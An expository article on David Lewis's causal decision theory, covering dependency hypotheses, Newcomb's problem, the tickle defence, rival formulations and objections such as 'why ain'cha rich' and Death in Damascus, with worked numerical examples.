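# David Lewis's Causal Decision Theory and Its Dependency Hypotheses

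## Why did Lewis think rational choice needs causal beliefs?

Causal decision theory (CDT) is a family of rules for rational choice that rank an agent's options by the results she expects them to bring about. Philosophers devised these rules in the 1970s and early 1980s to correct an older theory that leaves out causes. The American philosopher David Lewis gave one of CDT's standard formulations in his 1981 paper *Causal decision theory*. He calls the older theory "simple, elegant, powerful, and conceptually economical", but not quite right.

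The two theories share most of their apparatus, which Lewis describes as neutral ground in *Philosophical Papers Volume II*, where he reprinted the paper. An agent's credence in a proposition X, written C(X), is her degree of belief in it, a number from 0 to 1. She also values some possible worlds (complete ways things might be) more than others, by whatever standards she has. The expected value of a proposition, V(X), is how good she would expect the world to be if she learned that X is true. Her options are the most specific propositions she can make true at will. "I take an umbrella" could be an option, but "I take an umbrella and it rains" could not, since she doesn't control the rain. Her options form a partition, which is a set of propositions of which exactly one is true.

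To find the expected value of an option A, she divides the possibilities by some partition and averages over its members:

V(A) = Σ C(K/A) · V(AK)

Here K ranges over the members of the partition, AK is the proposition that A and K both hold, and C(K/A) is her credence in K conditional on A, or C(AK)/C(A). For now K may come from any partition, because the sum is the same whichever she uses. Evidential decision theory (EDT), which Lewis calls noncausal decision theory, is the rule to choose the option with the highest V. Its best-known exposition is Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965).

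Lewis acknowledges the appeal of the rule of maximizing V, which he puts as "You make the news, so make the news you like best". V(A) measures how welcome the news of A would be, and an agent has an unusual power over this sort of news, since she can learn that A holds by making it hold.

An example in a textbook chapter, *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, shows why the formula for V uses conditional credences. A student reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, and that in both cases she would have had more fun not studying. Suppose she values passing at 1 if she studies and 5 if she doesn't, and failing at −8 if she studies and −2 if she doesn't. Not studying is then better in each case. But she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and only 20% confident if she doesn't, so V is 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · (−8) = 0.1 for studying and 0.2 · 5 + 0.8 · (−2) = −0.6 for not studying,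 which means she should study. The calculation gives the effect of studying its proper weight without using any beliefs about causes. This is an attraction for anyone who finds causation an obscure notion (Bertrand Russell wanted the word out of philosophy altogether).

### Newcomb's problem

A problem arises when an act is evidence for something it does not help to cause. The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. The open one holds $1,000, and the closed one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the closed box alone or take both. A predictor has already guessed what she will do. He put the million in the closed box if he predicted that she would take only that box, and left it empty if he predicted that she would take both. She knows all this and knows that he is very reliable, and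 she cares only about the money.

| | Million in the closed box | Closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Say the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make, and count each dollar as one unit of value. Then

V(one box) = 0.99 · 1,000,000 + 0.01 · 0 = 990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.01 · 1,001,000 + 0.99 · 1,000 = 11,000

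A follower of EDT takes the closed box and leaves the thousand dollars on the table.

An argument from dominance favors taking both boxes instead. The million is in the box or it is not, and nothing the agent does now can change that. If it is there, taking both boxes gets her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is not, taking both gets her $1,000 instead of nothing. So she is $1,000 better off taking both boxes, whatever the predictor did. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* includes a variant of this argument that goes back to Nozick, in which a friend who has seen inside the closed box wishes the agent well and may signal which choice is better for her. The friend would signal "both" whether the box is full or empty. The agent can work this out without seeing the signal, and it would be odd to reject advice that she knows any well-informed friend would give.

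Like the student's bad argument, this one concludes that an option should be chosen because it is better in every column of the table. Her argument is bad because studying helps to bring about the pass. Taking one box, by contrast, does nothing to bring about the million. Conditional credences cannot capture this difference, because a strong correlation yields the same C(K/A) whether A causes K or merely accompanies it. The main argument for causal beliefs is that an agent has to consider what depends on her act to know when she may reason from dominance, and V does not include that information.

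### A small good and a great evil

Newcomb's problem involves a predictor with almost magical insight, and Lewis complains that some philosophers refused to learn anything from such a far-fetched story, so he gives a simpler case. Someone offers you a small good, which you can take or leave. You may also suffer a great evil, and you are convinced that nothing you do now affects whether you will. But you think that some earlier state, also beyond your control, would tend to make you both take the good and suffer the evil. Taking the good is therefore bad news. Lewis thinks it is plainly rational to take it anyway, because declining would not remove the earlier state if it obtains.

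Let G be the proposition that you take the good and E the proposition that you suffer the evil. The good adds g to the value of a world, the evil subtracts e, and a world with neither counts as zero. The formula for V then gives

V(G) = g − e · C(E/G)

V(not-G) = −e · C(E/not-G)

Declining has the higher expected value when −e · C(E/not-G) is greater than g − e · C(E/G). Rearrange, divide by e, and the condition becomes

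C(E/G) − C(E/not-G) > g/e

The left side measures how much more probable the evil is given that you take the good than given that you don't. The right side is the size of the good relative to the evil. When the evil is enormous, the right side is tiny, so even a weak correlation makes a follower of EDT decline the good.

Newcomb's problem is an instance of this. The small good is the open $1,000 and the great evil is missing the million, so g/e is 0.001. If the predictor is right with probability p about either choice, C(E/G) is p and C(E/not-G) is 1 − p, and the difference between them is 2p − 1. Taking one box has the higher V when this difference exceeds 0.001, which requires only that p exceed 0.5005, barely better than a coin toss. At 51%, the figures are 510,000 for one box and 491,000 for both. People guess each other's choices at least that well every day, so the complaint about magical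 predictors is mistaken.

Lewis also mentions even more ordinary medical cases, about eating eggs, smoking and loafing. The smoking case supposes, contrary to fact, that cigarettes are harmless and that a gene causes both lung cancer and a taste for smoking, a story like one the tobacco industry once promoted. In the numbers of *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, the pleasure of smoking is worth 1 and cancer is worth −10, and the agent's credence that she will get cancer is 0.8 if she smokes and 0.2 if she does not. V is −7 for smoking and −2 for abstaining. The difference in credence, 0.6, is far above the ratio g/e, 0.1. An agent who maximizes V therefore abstains, although she is certain that abstaining does not protect her from cancer, and her calculation would be the same if cigarettes did cause it.

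### Managing the news

Lewis charges that EDT in such cases endorses an "irrational policy of managing the news". The abstainer avoids a bad sign but does not change what it is a sign of, and Lewis compares her to an ostrich with its head in the sand. He stipulates that in these examples the dismay bad news brings is not a further harm, and that there is no merit in facing the worst bravely. Declining the good therefore accomplishes nothing, and Lewis concludes that a theory which favours it "stands refuted".

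Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, accept Lewis's charge against EDT but doubt that Newcomb's problem supports it. Functional decision theory also favours taking one box, but not because of the act's news value. On this theory, an agent chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. Taking one box is therefore not ostrich-like in itself. Isaacs and Levinstein also give little weight to a related oddity, that a follower of EDT in Newcomb's problem would pay to keep the contents of the closed box hidden. She knows that if she saw inside she would take both boxes, and she expects that the predictor would have foreseen this and left the closed box empty. The fee does something useful by her own lights, because it stops her later self from making a choice she now regards as worse.

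That excuse is not available in their own example. Captors toss a fair coin, and will free their prisoner, John, on heads and torture him on tails. Before he learns the result, he sits through two rounds with a lamp. After tails it flashes red with 90% probability and green otherwise; after heads the probabilities are reversed. Whenever he sees red he may pay $1 to rig the lamp so that it shows red in any later round, and the captors then wipe his memory. He is sure that he decides the same way every time he sees red, and he sees red now. Given that he does not pay, his credence in torture is 0.9. Given that he pays, this red may be a rigged one that followed an earlier red, which leaves his credence at 0.9, or it may have followed a green, in which case the two flashes cancel out and his credence is 0.5. His overall credence in torture given that he pays is therefore between these figures.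 Since he dreads torture far more than he minds losing a dollar, paying has the higher V, even though the dollar only makes the lamp less informative.

This looks like a pure case of ostrich behaviour, though it rests on a disputed premise about how someone who has lost track of the time should revise his credences. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that on one rival view the difference vanishes and EDT no longer favours paying. Lewis set aside agents who lose track of the time in 1981. His own examples avoid this complication, but they rely more heavily on the intuition that the small good is there for the taking.

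### The tickle defence

Some evidentialists share that intuition and deny that EDT conflicts with it. Suppose the gene works by producing a craving for cigarettes. A woman who notices the craving already has evidence that she carries the gene. Whether she then smokes gives her no further evidence about her genes, so EDT allows her to smoke if she enjoys it. This argument is called the "tickle defence", where the tickle is the craving.

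Not every case involves a noticeable craving, so the philosopher Ellery Eells generalised the idea. Khan (2023) sets out Eells's argument in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*. A rational agent acts on her beliefs and desires, so a hidden common cause can influence her act only through them. Given T, a full description of those beliefs and desires, the presence or absence of the cause does not change the probability of her act. Because probabilistic independence is symmetric, her act does not change the probability of the cause either. If she is certain of T, then C(E/G) equals C(E/not-G). The left side of Lewis's inequality is then zero, which does not exceed g/e, so EDT favours taking the good. The same reasoning favours taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

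In reply, Lewis accepts that a Newcomb problem cannot arise for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thinks decision theory should also serve partly rational agents. Something other than her beliefs and desires may influence such an agent's choices, or she may be unable to tell how strong those beliefs and desires are until she acts. In either case, her act still gives her new evidence. By the inequality, even slight ignorance is enough to create the problem. With Newcomb's sums, EDT favours one box if the two credences still differ by more than a tenth of a percentage point after self-scrutiny. Reducing the gap to that margin would take remarkable introspection.

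Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, thinks this reply judges EDT by the wrong standard. Causal theories also require more than ordinary people can manage, since their users must weigh every relevant hypothesis about what causes what, so he thinks we should compare the best version of each theory. He builds such a version of EDT by modelling deliberation as a process in time. The agent keeps shifting probability towards whichever act currently has the higher V, while her two conditional credences about the million move closer together as she learns more about her own state of mind. She may lean towards one box at first, but she ends up certain that she will take both. In an earlier model by Brian Skyrms, the conditional credences did not move closer together, and deliberation could stall while taking one box was still the more likely choice.

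Even so, Huttegger allows that the correlation can survive deliberation if the agent believes the predictor knows more than she does about how she decides, and he finds nothing irrational on its face in that belief. This is very nearly the situation Newcomb described. The method also has trouble with other problems. Khan applies it to a choice in which neither option is better in every possible state, and finds that where the evidential deliberator ends up can depend on the exact path her credences take. The defence therefore narrows the range of agents for whom the two theories disagree, but that range still includes the agents Lewis was asking about.

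Other evidentialists need no such defence, because they think one box is the right choice. Lewis remarks that many philosophers understand the issues very well and still disagree with him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* names Terry Horgan, Paul Horwich, Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden among those who have argued for one-boxing, mainly on the ground that one-boxers end up richer. Arif Ahmed and Wolfgang Spohn have defended it too. They differ from Lewis over a single term in the formula. Isaacs and Levinstein observe that an agent estimating how well she would do by choosing A may naturally want to look only at worlds in which she chooses A, where the probability of K is C(K/A). Lewis thought that when K concerns matters outside her control, she should instead use C(K), her credence in K before she supposes anything about what she will do.

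## What is a dependency hypothesis, and how does it yield expected utility?

Using C(K) instead of C(K/A) gives sensible results only if K ranges over the right partition. Suppose the student deciding whether to study divides the possibilities into passing and failing, and weights them by the same credences whichever option she is evaluating. Not studying then gets the higher value, because she has more fun that way whether she passes or fails. This is the same bad argument she made originally, now expressed as a weighted average. V is the same on every partition, but an average that uses unconditional credences can change with the partition, so Lewis has to specify which partition the agent should use.

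Lewis partitions the possibilities into dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis, K, is a maximally specific proposition about whether and how the things that matter to the agent depend causally on what she does now. It settles what each act would lead to but leaves open which one she chooses. One of the student's hypotheses is that she would pass if she studied and fail if she didn't. Another is that she would pass either way.

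These hypotheses form a partition because they are maximally specific. Any two disagree about what at least one act would lead to, so they cannot both be true, and at every possible world some complete account of what depends on the agent's acts is true. The agent also cannot influence which hypothesis is true. Suppose the student thinks that studying would turn her into the sort of person who passes when she studies. That just means she would pass if she studied, which the hypothesis already includes. Lewis claims only that the hypotheses are causally independent of her act, so her act may still be evidence about which of them is true.

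The causal expected utility of an option is then

U(A) = Σ C(K) · V(AK)

Lewis's rule is to choose the option with the highest U. The formulas for U and V differ only in their weights, which are C(K) for U and C(K/A) for V. Armendt (1986), in *A Foundation for Causal Decision Theory*, points out that U and V are equal whenever the act is no evidence about K, so that C(K/A) equals C(K) for every K. This condition holds in the student's case. Suppose her credence is 0.2 that she would pass either way, 0.7 that she would pass only if she studied, and 0.1 that she would fail either way. Her credence that she would pass is then 0.9 if she studied and 0.2 if she didn't, so U is 0.1 for studying and −0.6 for not studying, the same as the values of V.

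In Newcomb's problem the formulas come apart. There are two hypotheses to consider, one for each column of the payoff table: either the million is in the closed box or the box is empty. Let q be the agent's credence that the million is there. Then

U(one box) = 1,000,000 · q

U(both boxes) = 1,001,000 · q + 1,000 · (1 − q) = 1,000,000 · q + 1,000

The expected utility of taking both boxes is exactly $1,000 higher than that of taking one, whatever q is. The predictor's reliability doesn't change this difference, because it affects only how much evidence her choice gives about what is in the box.

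The same holds for every case of a small good and a great evil. Since the evil is outside her control, U(G) is g − e · C(E) and U(not-G) is −e · C(E). U(G) is therefore higher by g, the value of the good, however strongly taking the good indicates the evil.

### Bruce the cat

Newcomb's problem is unusual because the credences don't matter to the choice, but they do in Lewis's example of his cat Bruce. Lewis can brush Bruce, stroke him or leave him alone, and Bruce may purr loudly, purr softly or not purr. A dependency hypothesis assigns one of the three results to each of the three acts, so there are 3 · 3 · 3 = 27 hypotheses, though Lewis gives some of them very little credence.

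Suppose that only three hypotheses have non-negligible credence. Loud purring is worth 10, soft purring 6 and silence 0, while the effort of brushing subtracts 3 and the effort of stroking subtracts 1. These numbers are invented for illustration. The table gives V(AK) for each act and hypothesis.

| | Brushing brings loud purring, stroking soft, leaving alone none (credence 0.6) | He never purrs (0.3) | He always purrs softly (0.1) |
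|---|---|---|---|
| Brush | 7 | −3 | 3 |
| Stroke | 5 | −1 | 5 |
| Leave alone | 0 | 0 | 6 |

U(brush) = 0.6 · 7 + 0.3 · (−3) + 0.1 · 3 = 3.6

U(stroke) = 0.6 · 5 + 0.3 · (−1) + 0.1 · 5 = 3.2

U(leave alone) = 0.6 · 0 + 0.3 · 0 + 0.1 · 6 = 0.6

Brushing has the highest expected utility, although it is the worst of the three acts on two of the three hypotheses. Its utility is 2 higher than stroking's on the first hypothesis and 2 lower on each of the others, so it has a higher expected utility than stroking only if the first hypothesis has more than half of the credence.

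### Patterns of counterfactuals

A counterfactual is a statement of what would be true if something else were true. The first hypothesis in the table amounts to three counterfactuals: if Lewis brushed Bruce, Bruce would purr loudly; if he stroked him, Bruce would purr softly; if he left him alone, Bruce wouldn't purr. It takes all three together to express causal dependence. The third, for example, is also true on the second hypothesis, where Bruce never purrs, whatever Lewis does.

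Lewis allows a counterfactual into such a pattern only if its two halves describe entirely distinct occurrences, of a kind that can cause and be caused. He also excludes "back-tracking" counterfactuals, which rest on reasoning from an act back to what must have caused it and then forward to that cause's other effects. Suppose Lewis is sure that stroking has no influence on purring, but also that he would stroke Bruce only if he were in a certain mood, and that this mood makes Bruce purr softly by emotional telepathy. In one sense, Bruce would then purr softly if Lewis stroked him, but that is the wrong sense for deciding what to do.

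Another example with invented numbers shows why. If the values are those in the table and Lewis is evenly divided between the hypothesis that Bruce purrs softly whatever he does and the hypothesis that Bruce stays silent whatever he does, then U is 0.5 · 5 + 0.5 · (−1) = 2 for stroking and 0.5 · 6 = 3 for leaving Bruce alone, so there is no point in stroking him. If back-tracking were allowed, Bruce would purr softly if stroked and stay silent if left alone, so stroking would seem better, with a value of 5 against 0. Lewis would then be managing the news again, even though he was using a counterfactual theory.

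Lewis thinks we can pick out the causal counterfactuals without already using the notion of cause, and he tries to do so in other papers. His decision theory doesn't depend on whether he succeeds. It requires only that patterns of causal counterfactuals express the dependency hypotheses.

### When results are a matter of chance

The Bruce example also assumes that there is a definite result each act would have, which is harder to defend. Allan Gibbard and William Harper's decision theory, developed from a suggestion of Robert Stalnaker's, relies on this assumption. It weights the value of each outcome by the agent's credence that the outcome would come about if she took the option. Gallow (2024), in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, shows what happens if the assumption fails. Suppose someone asks you to pay $100 for a bet that returns $1 if a coin lands heads. You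 would lose either $99 or $100, but there is no fact about which. You then have zero credence that you would lose $99 if you bet, and zero credence that you would lose $100. The weighted sum is zero, so the theory ranks a terrible bet no lower than declining it.

If you bet on a coin toss, there may be no fact about how the coin would land, but it is true that the chance of heads would be one half. Lewis therefore puts the chances inside the counterfactuals, so that a dependency hypothesis assigns each act a chance distribution over results instead of a single result. The results must be described in enough detail that, once the agent knows the act and its result, learning which dependency hypothesis is true would not change how much the agent values the outcome. Lewis calls a partition of results with this property "rich".

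V(AK) is now the average value of the results, weighted by their chances. If Bruce would have a 70% chance of purring loudly when brushed and a 30% chance of staying silent, brushing is worth 0.7 · 7 + 0.3 · (−3) = 4 on that hypothesis. The agent then averages over hypotheses as before, but there are now more than 27 hypotheses because the chances can take any values from 0 to 1.

### Skyrms and Sobel

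Brian Skyrms proposed a formula of the same form as Lewis's but described its partition differently. His hypotheses specify the factors outside the agent's influence that are causally relevant to the outcomes of her acts. In the smoking case, the hypotheses would be that she has the gene and that she lacks it.

Lewis sees two ways to read Skyrms's factors outside the agent's influence. On a narrow reading, they are things like genes and lesions. An agent may be unsure which of these she can influence, and then she can't tell which belong in the partition. On a broad reading, how much influence she has over a lesion is itself a factor outside her influence, so the partition covers that uncertainty too. Lewis thinks Skyrms must have meant the broad reading, which turns his hypotheses into dependency hypotheses. The difference could matter in practice, because two agents who agree about every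 lesion and gene may still disagree about the laws of nature, and so about what would follow from what.

Armendt considers the two theories formally equivalent but prefers Skyrms's, and defends it against a complaint by Ellery Eells. Eells thought it unreasonable to expect an agent to find the right partition, since she would need a subtle understanding of what is causally relevant and what is outside her influence. Armendt replies with a set of axioms for rational preference. Any preferences that satisfy them can be represented by credences and utilities related by Skyrms's formula, and he uses the agent's preferences to state sufficient conditions for a partition to be suitable. Some of these preferences are conditional, such as preferring to have medical insurance on the hypothesis that one is in hospital. This answers the charge that the theory lacks a foundation. It is less help to an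 agent who is unsure what causes what, since her preferences will be just as unsettled.

Jordan Howard Sobel's version doesn't use the partition. For each possible world and each option A, he asks which worlds might come about if the agent took A there, and with what chances. He then divides her credence in the first world among those worlds in proportion to their chances. Philosophers call this "imaging". It differs from the ordinary way of supposing that A is true, which is to discard the worlds where A is false and scale up her credences in the rest.

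Newcomb's problem shows the contrast. Suppose the agent is equally likely to take one box or both, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. Her credences are 0.495 in taking one box with the million there, 0.005 in taking one box with it empty, 0.005 in taking both with the million there, and 0.495 in taking both with the closed box empty. If she discards the one-box worlds, her credence that the million is there falls to 0.01. If she images instead, she moves the credence of each one-box world to a two-box world with the same contents in the closed box, so her credence that the million is there stays at 0.5. Averaging over the imaged worlds gives $501,000 for taking both boxes and $500,000 for taking one, the same $1,000 gap as before.

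Gallow proves that the versions agree under certain conditions. Lewis's theory gives the same values as Gibbard and Harper's if there is always a definite outcome that each option would have, and if outcomes are combinations of acts and states that settle everything the agent cares about. Lewis's and Sobel's theories agree if each option would always produce definite chances, if imaging follows those chances, and if the agent has no evidence about the future that bypasses them. These conditions hold in most of the cases that philosophers discuss, which supports Lewis's claim that the theories have more in common than they appear to.

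James Joyce, who later developed a theory like Sobel's, thinks there is no definite chance that if you had one more child than you ever actually will, that child would grow up to be a dentist. If he is right, some options have no definite counterfactual chances, and Lewis's patterns don't cover every world. Lewis assumed that they do, though "not without misgivings", and said he might have to choose between his approach and Sobel's if the assumption failed.

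The condition about evidence excludes agents with foreknowledge, which is knowledge of future events that is caused by those events. Suppose a trustworthy crystal ball shows you winning a bet on a fair coin. The chance of winning is still one half, but your credence that you will win if you bet is close to 1. Lewis's V(AK) uses that credence, but Sobel's images do not if they follow the chances, so the two theories value the bet differently. Lewis set such agents aside, calling their decisions "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems". Gallow is less worried, arguing in *Decision and foreknowledge* that any real problems these cases raise for CDT are old ones in a new form.

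### Can an option rule out a hypothesis?

V(AK) is the value the agent expects given that A and K are both true. If they cannot both be true, V(AK) is undefined, and so is U(A). Lewis therefore assumes that every option is compatible with every dependency hypothesis. Wlodek Rabinowicz noticed in 1982 that this assumption conflicts with two others he expected Lewis to accept. One is that imaging sometimes divides a world's credence among several worlds. The other, called centering, is that when an option is already taken at a world, imaging on that option leaves all of that world's credence there.

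Suppose the agent can toss a fair coin or leave it in her pocket. If she leaves it there at some world, imaging on a toss divides that world's credence equally between heads and tails. Let K be the hypothesis that imaging on a toss divides credence in this way. If K is compatible with tossing, then K is true at some world where she tosses the coin, and imaging on a toss divides that world's credence too. But centering requires that world to keep all its credence, so the three assumptions are inconsistent.

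In a postscript, Lewis answers that he accepts centering only for "would" counterfactuals and never accepted it for images. Suppose an agent tosses a coin and it lands heads. At that world, the coin would land heads if she tossed it, but the chance of heads if she tossed it would still be one half, and imaging follows the chance. This seems a fair reply, since the way a coin lands doesn't alter the chance it had beforehand. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Letters from Long Ago*, nevertheless built a theory around "centered" chances, which depend partly on what happens after the choice. On this theory, an act that leads to disaster by a fluke has negative utility at the actual world, however unlikely the fluke was. He finds this more satisfying philosophically but admits that it rarely changes what an agent should do.

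Lewis concedes Rabinowicz's other criticism. He had identified dependency hypotheses with classes of worlds that have the same images. Such a class specifies how everything depends on the agent's acts, but his definition of a dependency hypothesis covers only the things she cares about. In the postscript he distinguishes "full" from "practical" dependency hypotheses and observes that his theory works equally well with either.

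The worry about undefined utilities persisted after this exchange. In *The faulty signal problem*, Listwa (2018) offers a new counterexample, which he says shows that Lewis's theory yields no recommendation in a wider class of decisions than Rabinowicz recognised. He traces the fault to V(AK), which Lewis calculates by conditionalising, that is, by treating the act as something the agent has learned. Listwa holds that this retains EDT's picture of the agent as a maker of evidence, and that only imaging captures what it is to suppose that one does something.

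Lewis had a reply to part of this. He thought a rational agent always keeps some credence, however small, that K is true and she takes A, and the formula works with any credence above zero. This helps when the combination of A and K is incredible, but not when it is impossible, because then there is no world to give the credence to. Gallow finds a case that comes close to this, involving a bet on the laws of nature, and has to imagine a world with trillions of duplicates of the agent to make the combination possible. Sobel's method has the advantage of never needing the combination, but this matters only in rather contrived decisions.

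### Causal or counterfactual?

Because the theory relies so heavily on counterfactuals, it may be unclear what makes it causal. Sobel at one point tried to make it strictly causal by counting a result as something an act would bring about only if it was true anyway or would be a causal consequence of the act. Schwarz, in *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory*, objects that this either changes nothing or makes the theory worse. If some worlds would come about without being causal consequences of the act, they drop out of the expected utility sum, and the remaining weights add up to less than 1. Doing A could then have a utility below 1 for an agent who cares only about doing A and values every A-world at 1.

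Hedden (2023), in *Counterfactual Decision Theory*, thinks that agents should evaluate acts by what would happen if they performed them, and that this theory is different from CDT and better. In one of his cases, you want a window broken, and someone else's rock is about to break it. If you make the effort to throw your own rock, it will knock the other one aside and break the window instead. Your throw would cause the good result, but the result doesn't depend on your throwing, and you plainly have no reason to throw.

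As Hedden acknowledges, Lewis's theory also advises against throwing. If a broken window is worth 10 and the effort of throwing subtracts 1, then U is 9 for throwing and 10 for doing nothing, because the window breaks either way on every hypothesis you take seriously. Hedden objects that this verdict departs from the idea behind CDT, that one should do what is likely to cause good results. Gallow replies by distinguishing two causal relations. Your throw would be the cause of the breaking, which matters for who pays for the window, but whether you throw has no influence on whether it breaks, and dependency hypotheses describe influence. Hedden does have a point against the informal statement of CDT, since Lewis wrote in his opening lines of what will "tend to cause good results".

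In another of Hedden's cases, the agent simply likes going for walks. Hedden suspects that CDT must ignore the value of a walk, because going for a walk doesn't cause itself. Gallow responds with an example in which CDT counts that value. You can walk or sit at home before dinner, and dessert will be cake or jello either way. Walking is worth 4 with cake and 2 with jello, while sitting at home is worth 2 with cake and 0 with jello. If you think cake and jello are equally likely, U is 3 for walking and 1 for sitting at home. The walk counts because V(AK) is the value of the act and the hypothesis together, as did the effort of brushing in Bruce's case. Hedden's remaining case involves bets about the laws of nature. Gallow argues that the verdict there depends on how one reads the counterfactuals, which is a question for Hedden's theory as much as for Lewis's.

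Gallow's reading of Lewis is the better supported one. Lewis used counterfactuals throughout, but kept them out of his definition of a dependency hypothesis so that people with other accounts of causal influence could adopt the same rule. He claimed that an agent should maximise U and, "much more tentatively", that chance counterfactuals capture every dependency hypothesis. A reader can accept the first claim while rejecting the second.

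## Which objections does the theory face, and how good are the replies?

### One-boxers end up richer

People who take one box in Newcomb's problem usually leave with a million dollars, while people who take both usually leave with a thousand. One-boxers therefore taunt two-boxers by asking why they aren't rich if they are so smart. Lewis replies in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that two-boxers are poor because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He argues that they never had a choice about the million, because the closed box was already empty when they chose.

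Lewis then asks whether one-boxers must at least grant that a predictor could reward irrationality, whatever rationality turns out to be. He concludes, to his regret, that they need not. Suppose the predictor announces that from now on he will leave the million only if he expects the agent to make the choice with the lower V. If that choice is taking one box, then taking one box almost certainly comes with the million, so it has the higher V after all. The same contradiction arises if the choice is taking both. If the two are tied, he never leaves the million, so the extra thousand gives taking both the higher V and breaks the tie. Since nobody could face such a problem, a follower of EDT can never expect the choice she regards as irrational to be rewarded, whereas a follower of CDT expects exactly that in Newcomb's problem. Lewis calls the dispute a standoff.

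In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a one-boxer, Erica, uses long-run averages to argue her case to a two-boxer, Chloe. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, one-boxers average $900,000 a round and two-boxers average $101,000. Over enough rounds, the players' actual averages will almost certainly come close to these figures. Chloe replies that riches don't always show that someone chose well. In an earlier game both boxes were transparent, and Fred, who could see a million in one of them, left the thousand in the other. Erica agrees that Fred chose badly, though he ended up richer than she did. But she thinks the comparison is unfair, because Fred had different evidence and so faced a different choice, while she and Chloe faced the same one. Arif Ahmed makes the same distinction.

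Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, points out that the average return in Erica's calculation is V, so using it as the test of a rational choice assumes that EDT is right. He compares Newcomb's problem to a game in which an observer puts the million in the closed box for anyone he judges to have blue eyes. A blue-eyed player who always takes one box gets rich, and a green-eyed player who always takes both stays poor. But the blue-eyed player is rich because of her opportunities, and she gives up $1,000 each time she leaves the second box. Wells thinks the same is true of one-boxers, whom the predictor rewards for some feature of their brains. The parallel is not exact, because a player who knows her eye colour learns nothing about the closed box from her own choice, so she should take both according to EDT too. A one-boxer can answer that in Newcomb's problem the choice is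 correlated with the better opportunities.

Wells has a better argument, which uses a game that gives everyone the same opportunities but leaves followers of EDT poorer than followers of CDT. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice. The player can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, and paying gets her nothing extra. A reliable predictor has guessed whether she will pay. If the box holds the check and he predicted that she would take it for free, he turned a light on. If it holds the invoice and he predicted that she would pay, he left the light off. In the other two cases he tossed a coin to decide whether to turn it on. She may look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

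Once a follower of EDT sees the light, her own choice becomes evidence about what is in the box. If the light is on and she pays for the box, it must hold the check (assuming the predictor never errs). If the light is on and she takes the box for free, the chance of the check is only two thirds. These are the values of V in dollars:

| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for the box | 3,000 | −3,667 |
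| Take it for free | 2,667 | −4,000 |

She pays for the box whatever the light shows. Before looking, she knows that this would lose her $2,000 on average, so she prefers to pay the $2,000 fee and then take the box for free, for an average loss of $1,000 including the fee. A follower of CDT looks at the light, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average.

An evidentialist could avoid the loss if she could bind herself in advance to take the box for free. Wells replies that the causalist cannot bind herself either and still does better, so this inability doesn't explain the difference. The reply seems right. An evidentialist who thinks being richer in Newcomb's problem counts in favour of her theory has to explain why being poorer here doesn't count against it. Wells's reply does not prove EDT false, however, since an evidentialist can still defend each of her choices by the news it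 brings.

Two papers from 2026 approach the dispute differently. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that philosophers claim one theory does better than another without saying how they measure it. His measure is the average result if a policy-maker made everyone follow the theory, through education for instance. Let Δ be how much more probable a prediction of two-boxing would be if everyone followed CDT than if everyone followed EDT. CDT's average exceeds EDT's by

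1,000 − 1,000,000 · Δ

so CDT does better only if Δ is below 0.001. If the predictor relies on facts such as age and education, which a change of theory would leave as they are, Δ is zero and CDT wins by $1,000. If he reads people's body language or brain activity, Δ may be close to 1, and EDT wins by almost $999,000.

This makes the disagreement precise, but it addresses which theory a policy-maker should teach before the predictor acts. A two-boxer can agree that EDT is the one to teach when Δ is large and still recommend taking both boxes once they are filled.

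Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, thinks that the right choice depends on how the predictor works. A realistic predictor would exploit statistical patterns in what people choose. He could be accurate enough for EDT to favour one box, and Neal argues that one should then take both. Nearly perfect prediction, he thinks, would require simulating the participant's thoughts. If consciousness depends only on how a mind functions, the simulation is conscious too, and the agent can't tell whether she is the participant or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice helps to cause what goes into the box. Suppose her credence in this is s, and that she cares about the real participant's winnings in either case. Then

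U(one box) − U(both boxes) = 1,000,000 · s − 1,000 · (1 − s)

which is positive once s is above about 0.001. On this account CDT also favours one box when the predictor is nearly perfect, so its followers get rich where one-boxers do best. The argument relies on a disputed view of consciousness, and on the claim that nothing except simulation could be so accurate.

### Choices that undermine themselves

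As an agent becomes surer that she will take both boxes, she also becomes surer that the closed one is empty. This changes C(K) but not the theory's recommendation. In other cases the recommendation changes too. The best known is Death in Damascus, which Gibbard and Harper introduced in 1978. A traveller learns that Death is coming for her, and she can go to Damascus or Aleppo. Death will go to the city listed in his appointment book, which was drawn up weeks ago and records where he expects to find her. His predictions are almost always right, and nothing she does now affects the entry.

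Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, works through the case with survival worth 10 and death worth 0. Suppose the traveller starts with a credence of 0.6 that the book says Damascus and 0.4 that it says Aleppo. Then

U(Damascus) = 0.6 · 0 + 0.4 · 10 = 4

U(Aleppo) = 0.6 · 10 + 0.4 · 0 = 6

She sets out for Aleppo. But setting out is evidence that she will end up there, and so that Death will too. Once she is 80% confident of going to Aleppo, her credence that the book says Aleppo is also about 0.8, so U is about 2 for Aleppo and 8 for Damascus. In general, U for each city is about 10 · (1 − her credence that she will go there), so whichever city she settles on, she will think she should have chosen the other.

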